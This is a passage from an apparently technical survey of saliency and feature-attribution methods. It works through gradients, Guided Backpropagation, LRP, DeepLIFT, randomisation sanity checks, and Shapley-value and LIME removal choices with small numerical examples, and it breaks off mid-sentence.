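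A function of two features shows how leakage happens. Suppose every input has $+1$ or $-1$ in one of two positions and 0 in the other, and the class is the sign of the nonzero entry. The function $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ classifies every input correctly. At $(1, 0)$ its gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the empty position looks as important as the one with the signal. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width. Their inputs have $d$ blocks, and the signal appears in a random one of the first $d/2$. They showed that some classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes has a loss gradient that, for every input, has the same magnitude in all of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the rest. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds such a classifier, but in an experiment with ten positions and 10,000 hidden units,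 an ordinary network did weight all five possible signal positions equally.

Adversarial training removed much of the problem. It makes a network robust to small input changes by training it on inputs altered to raise its error. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of robust networks highlighted only the digit, and on the natural images their top-ranked pixels were the more informative ones. But a robust network is a different model, so its clean maps cannot explain the ordinary network's predictions.

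Multiplying the gradient by the input fixes the two-feature example, turning $(1, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$, because the irrelevant feature is zero. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same answer. In BlockMNIST, however, the null block contains visible lines, and multiplying their nonzero pixels by a nonzero gradient still gives them a nonzero score.

The leaked gradient is still a correct derivative. Drawing part of a digit in the null block might well change the output, and the gradient reflects that sensitivity. The gradient misleads someone who takes the bright area as the evidence behind this particular prediction. The mistake is easy to spot in BlockMNIST because anyone can see which block contains the digit. On a medical scan, where a lesion could appear almost anywhere, a user would have no such way to tell the evidence in this patient's image from the places where the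 network has learned to respond to one.

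## Modified backpropagation and tests on randomised networks

Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM start from the network's true derivatives. Other methods change the rules of backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation that carries the gradient from the output back to the input. The resulting maps often look cleaner than gradient maps. However, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some of them hardly change when random numbers replace the network's learned weights.

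### DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation

Suppose a ReLU inside the network received the number $z$ on the forward pass, and a gradient $R$ reaches it from the layers above on the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation lets $R$ through if the unit was on and replaces it with zero if the unit was off. DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus designed to trace a unit's activity back to the pixels, lets $R$ through whenever $R$ is positive, even if the unit was off. Guided Backpropagation requires both conditions. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, set out the rules side by side:

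$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Gradient:}\quad & \mathbb{1}[z>0]\,R\\
\text{DeconvNet:}\quad & \mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R\\
\text{Guided Backpropagation:}\quad & \mathbb{1}[z>0]\,\mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains that negative gradients are blocked because they lower the activation of the unit being visualised. Blocking them leaves fewer pixels highlighted and makes the picture sharper.

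Blocking negative gradients can also remove real evidence. In the running example, $f = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, the hidden unit is active at $(0.4, 0.4)$, so increasing either feature lowers the unit's value and raises the output. The true gradient there is $(1, 1)$. But the gradient passed back to the ReLU is $-1$, which Guided Backpropagation sets to zero, so it returns $(0, 0)$.

The attribution also depends on how the network computes the function. For inputs with a non-negative sum, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is the same function as the running example. At $(1, 1)$ the true gradient is $(0, 0)$ for both networks. Guided Backpropagation gives $(0, 0)$ for the original and $(1, 1)$ for the rewritten one, because it keeps the positive gradient from the first term and drops the negative gradient from the second, which should cancel it.

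### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, whose criticism of gradients supplied the running example. It replaces each derivative with a ratio of finite differences from a baseline. If the input to a ReLU is $z_0$ at the baseline and $z$ at the actual input, and its output is $h_0$ and $h$, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies the signal by

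$$\frac{h - h_0}{z - z_0}.$$

In the running example, moving from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ changes the hidden unit's input from 1 to $-1$ and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in output to the change in input is $-1/-2 = 0.5$. Multiplying this ratio by the two weights of $-1$ and by the change of 1 in each feature gives attributions of 0.5 each, which satisfy completeness. The derivative at $(1, 1)$ is zero but the ratio isn't, so DeepLIFT avoids the saturation problem here.

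Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as a quantity of relevance and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. Unit $i$ in one layer contributes $z_{ij} = w_{ij}h_i$ to unit $j$ in the next, where $h_i$ is its activation and $w_{ij}$ is the connecting weight. The basic rule gives unit $i$ the relevance

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

For each unit $j$ the fractions add up to 1, so $\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j$. Total relevance is conserved across layers and equals the output score, provided that the biases count as extra inputs with their own share of the relevance.

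Other versions of LRP preserve the total relevance but distribute it differently. Suppose a unit has relevance 2 and receives contributions of 3, 1 and $-2$. The basic rule passes back 3, 1 and $-2$. The $z^+$ rule counts only positive contributions, so it passes back 1.5, 0.5 and 0. A more general rule weights the positive shares by $\alpha$ and the negative shares by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ to preserve the total.

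In common cases these methods add nothing to gradient times input. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that the basic LRP rule equals gradient times input in networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. To see why, let $g_j$ be the derivative of the output with respect to $h_j$, and suppose that $R_j = h_j g_j$, as holds at the output. If unit $j$ is on, $h_j$ equals the denominator $\sum_k z_{kj}$ and cancels it. If the unit is off, $h_j$ is zero and so is its relevance. The sum is then

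$$R_i = h_i\sum_{j\ \text{on}} w_{ij}\,g_j = h_i g_i,$$

and the same step repeats down to the input.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also gives gradient times input for a ReLU network with no biases and a baseline of zero, as Adebayo and colleagues report from earlier work. Without biases, every unit is at zero when the input is zero, so the ratio becomes $h/z$. That is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off, exactly like the derivative. The running example has a bias of 1, which is why the methods disagree there:

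| Method | Scores at $(0.4, 0.4)$ | Scores at $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| DeconvNet | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| Guided Backpropagation | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| DeepLIFT, baseline $(0, 0)$ | $(0.4, 0.4)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ |
| LRP, basic rule | $(0.4, 0.4)$ | $(0, 0)$ |

At $(1, 1)$ LRP conserves relevance perfectly, but it assigns all of it to the bias.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

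Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that outlines sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses neither a model nor training data, so looking at a map is a poor way to tell whether it depends on the network. They designed two tests to replace visual inspection.

The weight test compares a trained network's maps with maps computed for the same images after random weights replace learned ones. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works downwards until no learned weights remain. Independent randomisation replaces one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. In the label test, a new network is trained on shuffled labels until its accuracy on the shuffled data exceeds 95 per cent. This network has memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images.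 If a method produces much the same maps for both networks, those maps cannot explain what the original network learned about the relation between images and labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights they randomised in 17 steps, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They ran the label test on the smaller networks. They compared maps using the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. For photographs they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images, and a correlation between summaries of edge directions. They checked that unrelated random maps scored close to zero on these measures.

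Gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed with the weights. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. For a network that estimates children's ages from skeletal X-rays, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and a copy with entirely random weights.

Sixt and colleagues confirmed that part of this result came from a bug in the original code, which kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical when early layers changed. In their own run, the maps still did not change when they randomised the last layer. The method therefore still fails the test, but its maps depend on some of the weights, not on none of them as the original results suggested.

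In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of Inception had been randomised. The SSIM between the original and new maps stayed high, as did the rank correlation of their absolute scores. But the rank correlation of their signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The cause is the multiplication by the input, which keeps the black background of a handwritten digit at zero. A random gradient randomises the signs of the scores along the pen strokes, but the strokes still have larger absolute scores than the background, so a heat map of absolute values still shows a digit. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random vectors in place of gradients, and found that the structure of the image dominated the product.

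Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, separated the two factors. Without the factor $x - x'$, Integrated Gradients maps for Inception looked random from the third step of the cascade onwards, and their SSIM with the original maps was roughly half that of the full version. They also tested BERT, a language model, on the sentiment of film reviews. Scores with and without the factor both changed as soon as randomisation began, and their median cosine similarity with the original scores was close to zero. A word's score is a sum over the many numbers in its embedding, so positive and negative terms cancel and little of the input's structure remains. The reported averages come from only ten samples, but this cancellation follows from the formula. They advise users to compare maps with and without the factor.

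In the label test, gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps changed mainly in sign, so an analyst could mistake a map from the network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one.

Convolution can also produce edges in the gradient map of an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single random filter of 3 by 3 pixels, a ReLU and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighbouring ReLUs are on. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there. It changes at the edges of objects, so the gradient map outlines them.

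### Guided Backpropagation as image recovery

Nie and colleagues explain why Guided Backpropagation maps survive random weights. They consider a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, in which all the weights are random Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Let $y$ be one small patch of the image. A filter $w$ is on at this patch if $w^{\top}y > 0$, meaning that it points to the same side as the patch. Averaged over random filters, with those that are off counting as zero, the result points exactly along the patch:

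$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbb{1}[w^{\top}y>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its output weight. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive output weights, so the sum for each patch is close to a positive multiple of the patch. Combining these sums gives an approximate copy of the image, whichever class is being explained. In the true gradient, the output weights have both signs, so the filters cancel and leave noise.

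DeconvNet also gives noise in this simple network, because its backward pass ignores whether a filter was on. Adding max-pooling makes the image reappear. Max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each small window, and that value usually comes from a unit that is on, so DeconvNet then sends its signal back mostly through units that were on.

The recovery works because each convolutional filter covers only a small patch, and a modest number of random filters can determine the patch's direction. In one experiment, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units recovered a small picture less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

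Guided Backpropagation maps of a trained VGG-16 leave out much of the background. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the trained convolutional layers, which block patches without the patterns they have learned. When they kept those layers and randomised only the fully connected ones above, the map stayed almost the same. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, switching between two random classes changed gradient maps far more than Guided Backpropagation maps.

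### Products of non-negative matrices

The $z^+$ version of LRP fails for another reason, which Sixt and colleagues identified. It passes relevance back through each layer by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. Each multiplication mixes the columns of the earlier product with non-negative weights, which brings their directions closer together. Under mild conditions, the product converges to a rank-one matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. The map at the input then has the same pattern whatever vector one starts with at the output, and only its scale can vary.

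A case with two units per layer shows how quickly this happens. Suppose every layer shares relevance according to

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After four layers, relevance that starts entirely on one class, $(1, 0)$, becomes $(0.575, 0.425)$, and relevance that starts entirely on the other, $(0, 1)$, becomes $(0.567, 0.433)$. The columns of $A$ add up to 1, so the rule conserves total relevance at every step, but it still loses the information about which class the user chose.

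To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues inserted random relevance vectors near the output and compared their directions after the backward pass. On the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, every modified rule they tested except basic LRP and DeepLIFT gave the vectors a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. They also compared maps for an image's true class with maps for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. With the $z^+$ rule, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image were almost identical.

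Basic LRP avoids convergence because it is gradient times input and keeps negative entries. In DeepLIFT, positive and negative relevance can influence each other as they pass through a linear layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the mixing had prevented convergence.

A common compromise uses the basic rule for the fully connected layers and the $\alpha\beta$ rule for the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the resulting maps changed when the network was randomised, but mostly whole regions became brighter or darker while the fine detail stayed the same. A reader therefore cannot tell from the name "LRP" whether a map depends on the class. Sarpong and Commey sensibly count a modified backward rule among the hidden choices behind failed sanity checks.

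Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed because photographs in the usual datasets show a single object, so a map for the wrong class still looks right. They add that the problem may not affect some uses. Signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, for example, may consist of local features with no competing evidence elsewhere in the image.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose one explanation for both failures. They argue that Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule both filter out negative terms, leaving a weighted average of the active neurons' weights that points towards the input. Randomising a layer doesn't disturb this alignment, but other changes can. When they set most of the weights to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. They take this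 as evidence against the rank-one account, which they read as predicting that no change to the top layers would matter. This evidence is weaker than they suggest because Sixt and colleagues measured convergence separately at each position in a convolutional layer. Deleting weights could cut off some positions and change the map without contradicting that measurement.

### Objections to the test

A trained network and a random one may produce similar maps because both maps are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. The map of a random network that represents the image reasonably well may therefore highlight the digit, as should a correct map of the trained network. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses.

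Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network. In one, they added a shape to some digit images and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape, each to 99 per cent accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps looked different from a random network's. In another task, they placed two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. After they fine-tuned a network to about 77 per cent accuracy, its Guided Backpropagation map covered the espresso that determined the label but not the baboon next to it. Plain gradients did equally well on these tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the randomisation test to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation.

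These experiments rely on visual inspection of example maps, but they do show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. They are also compatible with the account of Nie and colleagues, because a network trained to ignore digits may learn convolutional filters that block them, and Guided Backpropagation is sensitive to those filters. The objection does not apply to the experiments that keep the network and the image the same and change only the class, because confounding by the task cannot explain why a map for "cat" matches a map for "dog".

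Another objection concerns the order of randomisation. According to Zheng and colleagues, Binder and colleagues found that randomisation tests rank methods differently from tests that delete features. Binder and colleagues argued that randomising from the top down tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so units with large activations still contribute strongly. On this view, some of the similarity between the maps comes from the partly randomised network itself, and it is unfair to penalise a method for showing it.

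Zheng and colleagues accept that the rankings conflict but dispute the cause. In VGG-16, they propagated relevance back from either the top 10 per cent of a layer's activations or the bottom 10 per cent of its positive activations. The two maps were the same when propagation started from higher layers, so large activations cannot be the whole explanation. This result does not answer the fairness objection, because the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of a top-down cascade.

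Zheng and colleagues list proposals to repair the test itself by changing how the maps are processed before comparison, choosing the task more carefully and averaging over samples to reduce the influence of noise. Processing matters because Integrated Gradients appears to pass with signed ranks and fail with absolute values. Noise gives a method an unfair advantage, because a map full of random specks will differ from any other map.

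### Random networks as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that saliency maps and many other methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, a problem it compares to one in neuroscience. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number and some came out positive by chance.

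The proposed remedy is to treat every interpretability claim as a statistical one and the random network as its null hypothesis. The researcher chooses a number $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits the network. For an attribution method, $T$ could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of changing the features. The researcher computes $T$ for the trained network, randomises the network $B$ times, applies the same method to each copy and calculates

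$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or about 0.048. Unlike the original sanity checks, this test compares how well each explanation fits its own network, so a method does not fail merely because two maps look alike.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the test on probes, simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information was already in the word embeddings and was still present after passing through random layers.

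Another experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance. This fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained layers did better than that by the end of the network, so they had added some spatial structure, but far less than one would infer from a comparison with guessing.

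The meaning of a positive result therefore depends on the choice of null hypothesis. Comparison with a fully random network tests whether training matters at all, while randomising one block tests whether that block matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this kind of correction a low bar. Suppose two internal units each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Explanations that name only the first unit or only the second fit the network's behaviour equally well, and a comparison with random networks cannot distinguish between them.

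### What a pass or a failure establishes

If a method fails a randomisation test, its map, as drawn and compared, doesn't depend on the weights or labels that the experimenter changed. Whether that disqualifies the method depends on what it is used for. Guided Backpropagation may still help someone see which parts of an image get through the convolutional layers, but it cannot explain why a network chose "cat" over "dog". The derivation and the experiments that changed only the class support this conclusion, as does the randomisation test. Integrated Gradients appeared to fail largely because of how its maps were displayed, since its signed scores had changed from the start.

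Passing a randomisation test is much weaker evidence than failing one. A program that ignored the image and used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass both the weight test and the label test. Gradients also pass, yet on BlockMNIST they highlighted a block that had almost no influence on the prediction. To find out whether the network uses the highlighted features, one has to change them and see how the output changes.

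## Removing features with occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Removal methods alter the input and measure how the output changes. They work for any model you can run, including models without gradients, such as decision trees. They differ in which features they remove together and in what they replace a removed feature with.

### Occlusion

Occlusion is ablation of one feature at a time. With $x'_i$ as the baseline value, the score of feature $i$ is

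$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_1, \dots, x'_i, \dots, x_d).$$

For a photograph, the software usually slides a grey square over the picture and scores each position.

In the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$, replacing $x_1$ gives $f(0, 1) = 1$ and replacing $x_2$ gives $f(1, 0) = 1$. Neither change lowers the output, so occlusion gives $(0, 0)$. The gradient was also $(0, 0)$, but it reflects only tiny changes to the input. Occlusion removes a whole feature, and the remaining one is enough to keep the output at its maximum. Removing both would reduce the output to 0.

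### Shapley values

To detect this kind of redundancy, a method has to remove features in combination. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, does so by adding the players of a game one at a time. It credits each player with the increase in the joint payoff when that player joins. This increase depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order.

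For attribution, the players are the features. A set $S$ of present features is called a coalition, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only those features are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

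With two features, both fractions are one half. In the running example,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big] = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.5,$$

and $\phi_2$ is the same. The second bracket is the occlusion score. Occlusion measures only what a feature adds when all the others are present, while the Shapley value also counts what it adds when some of them are missing.

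Both answers are correct. Someone deciding whether to disconnect one of two sensors needs occlusion's score of zero, because the output will stay the same. Someone dividing the output of 1 between the sensors needs the Shapley value of 0.5. A reader who confuses the two scores could conclude from the zeros that neither feature matters, or from a score of 0.5 that losing the feature would halve the output. Shapley values also don't distinguish this function from the product $x_1 x_2$, where both features are necessary at the same input. They are again 0.5 each, while occlusion gives 1 each. Telling the two functions apart with Shapley-style scores requires a separate score for the interaction.

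Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each. Users often cite this uniqueness theorem as a reason to trust the scores. But the theorem applies to a game that is already defined, and to explain a model, one must first define the game by choosing $v$. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that the uniqueness claim is meaningless in practice because several reasonable definitions of $v$ give very different results.

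### LIME and the SHAP approximations

The formula uses the value of each of the $2^d$ coalitions. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 coalitions, and Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond 20 features. If each value is an average over 100 replacements for the missing features, the calculation takes more than 100 million model runs. One remedy is to average a feature's contribution over $M$ randomly sampled orders of the features. This gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, with variance proportional to $1/M$.

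LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, is another way of using a limited number of runs. It makes copies of the input with random sets of features removed, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear function to the results. If $z_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, LIME chooses the scores that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(v(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2.$$

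The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, so it determines how local the explanation is.

The running example has four possible copies, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four have equal weight, LIME gives each feature 0.5. If each removed feature multiplies a copy's weight by 0.1, the scores fall to about 0.09. They approach occlusion's score of 0 as that factor shrinks. LIME's scores need not satisfy completeness. With equal weights, the fitted function predicts 1.25 at the original input instead of 1.

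In 2017 Lundberg and Lee proved that one choice of weights makes this regression return the exact Shapley values:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d - |z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features present. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or all are absent, which forces the fitted function to match both outputs and so guarantees completeness. Their method, KernelSHAP, saves time by fitting the regression to a sample of the coalitions.

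KernelSHAP belongs to the SHAP family of methods. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate the scores exactly in time proportional to $TLD^2$, for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and depth $D$. DeepSHAP adapts DeepLIFT's rules to neural networks, and GradientSHAP averages over baselines, as Expected Gradients does.

### What replaces a removed feature

The value function $v(S)$ depends on what fills the gaps. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists the three most popular choices: a fixed baseline value, marginal removal and conditional removal. Chen and colleagues called marginal removal interventional and conditional removal observational. In symbols, the three choices are

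$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Fixed:}\quad & v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\\
\text{Marginal:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]\\
\text{Conditional:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of missing features. Suppose a medical record gives a patient's age as six and the method removes the height. A fixed replacement might be the average height of all patients. Marginal removal uses the height of a random patient, who may be an adult, while conditional removal uses the height of another six-year-old.

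Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simple case in which the choice between conditional and marginal removal matters. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value. The input is $(1, 1)$ and the average output is 0.5. Under conditional removal, knowing either feature reveals the other, so $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are both 1. Each feature then receives $\frac12(1 - 0.5) + \frac12(1 - 1) = 0.25$, even though the model ignores $x_2$. Under marginal removal, knowing $x_2$ leaves the expected output at 0.5, so $x_2$ scores 0 and $x_1$ scores 0.5.

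However, marginal removal gets this more sensible answer by running the model on $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, inputs that never occur. A second model, $g(x_1, x_2) = 11x_1 - 10x_2$, shows why that can be a problem. It gives the same output as $f$ on every input that occurs, but 11 at $(1, 0)$ and $-10$ at $(0, 1)$.

| Replacement for removed features | Scores for $f$ | Scores for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(11, -10)$ |
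| Marginal draws | $(0.5, 0)$ | $(5.5, -5)$ |
| Conditional draws | $(0.25, 0.25)$ | $(0.25, 0.25)$ |

Conditional scores depend only on inputs that occur, so they cannot distinguish the two models. The other two methods report large opposing weights that cancel on real data. *InstaSHAP* criticises them for this, saying they overemphasise the model's algebraic structure at the expense of its statistical structure. But an engineer worried that one of the two measurements might fail would want to know about those weights.

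A neural network's outputs on off-manifold inputs may not reflect anything it learned. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Marginal removal of the third feature almost always produces an input that breaks this rule, and the model's output on that input affects the explanation of an ordinary one. The paper also describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness. They built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

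### The case for each kind of removal

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal with an argument about causes. They separate a feature of a person or object from the number that someone feeds into the program. Age and income may be correlated in the world, but a user can type in a different age and leave the income alone. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ means setting a variable instead of observing it,

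$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $Y$ is the program's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The equation requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world, because it concerns only the program.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP approximates them with marginal ones by assuming that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with marginal expectations, so they regard efforts to estimate the conditional ones better as a mistake. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional Shapley values, takes the opposite view and warns that marginal scores mislead when features are highly dependent. The causal argument establishes that marginal removal measures what the program does with its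 inputs, but it does not refute the objection that the program's response to impossible inputs may be uninformative.

Conditional removal is difficult in practice because the conditional distributions are usually unknown. Sundararajan and Najmi examined the obvious estimate, which averages the model's output over the training examples that match the input on the known features. With continuous measurements, often no other example shares any of the input's values, so fixing a single feature leaves only the input itself. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be.

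They also tested the method on records of 442 diabetes patients. A lasso regression used three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The seven unused features still had nonzero conditional Shapley values, but their scores with a fixed baseline were zero. They worry that an analyst checking a model for discrimination would wrongly conclude that it used a forbidden feature. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates conditional Shapley values with large pretrained models for tables, but better estimates will not remove this effect, because even the exact values gave 0.25 to the ignored feature in the two-feature case.

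Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 and also object that conditional scores depend on how many features the analyst lists. Suppose that in the running example the two features are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is 0.75, and at $(1, 1)$ each feature has a conditional Shapley value of 0.125. If a third feature duplicates $x_2$, each of the three gets 0.083, so the score of $x_1$ falls by a third although the predictions are unchanged. If $x_2$ were a protected attribute and the duplicate a harmless-looking stand-in, two audits of the same model could produce different scores. One proposed repair considers only orders in which causes come before their effects, but the analyst must then know which features cause which.

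### Missingness bias

With images and text, replacements are usually cruder than random draws, such as black patches or a placeholder for each missing word. These can push a classifier towards one class regardless of what they cover, an effect called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a fine-tuned image classifier correctly labelled "tumor". Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changed the classifier's answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. LIME or SHAP would then credit those irrelevant parts with supporting the diagnosis.

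The usual measure of this bias, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs. If $q_c$ is the frequency of class $c$ with masking and $p_c$ the frequency without it, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

A classifier that splits clean scans equally between two classes but labels 80 per cent of masked scans healthy has a bias of about 0.19, using natural logarithms.

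Earlier remedies retrained the model on masked inputs, changed its architecture or generated more realistic replacements. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which takes much less computation. It leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction, $Wz + b$, to its logits $z$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the clean one. With two classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only six numbers in total, and the fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also global.

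On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often did as well as or better than remedies that need more computation. On the brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest after the correction were also better at preserving the prediction on their own. XGBoost, a popular tree-based model with built-in support for missing values, was more biased on two of the three tabular datasets when it used that support.

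These results show that a simple correction can restore the balance of predicted classes, but balance is a weak test, because a classifier that labelled masked scans at random in the right proportions would pass it. Some shift towards "healthy" is also justified when the mask hides the tumour. Hidden tumours can't fully explain the skew on the brain scans, since it persisted when Sridhar and colleagues left uncovered the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. But MCal trains the model to repeat its original prediction even when the mask hides the evidence for it. The attributions also describe the corrected model, so they explain the original only to the extent that the two behave alike.

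### Exact scores that rank an irrelevant feature first

Attributions can also go wrong without correlated features or strange inputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) discusses a small decision tree with two binary features. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is 1.5 when $x_2 = 1$ and $-0.5$ when $x_2 = 0$. All four inputs are equally likely, so marginal and conditional removal agree and no input is off-manifold.

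At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1, and $x_1 = 1$ is enough to guarantee it. The average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 when only $x_1$ is known and 1.25 when only $x_2$ is known. The exact Shapley values are therefore

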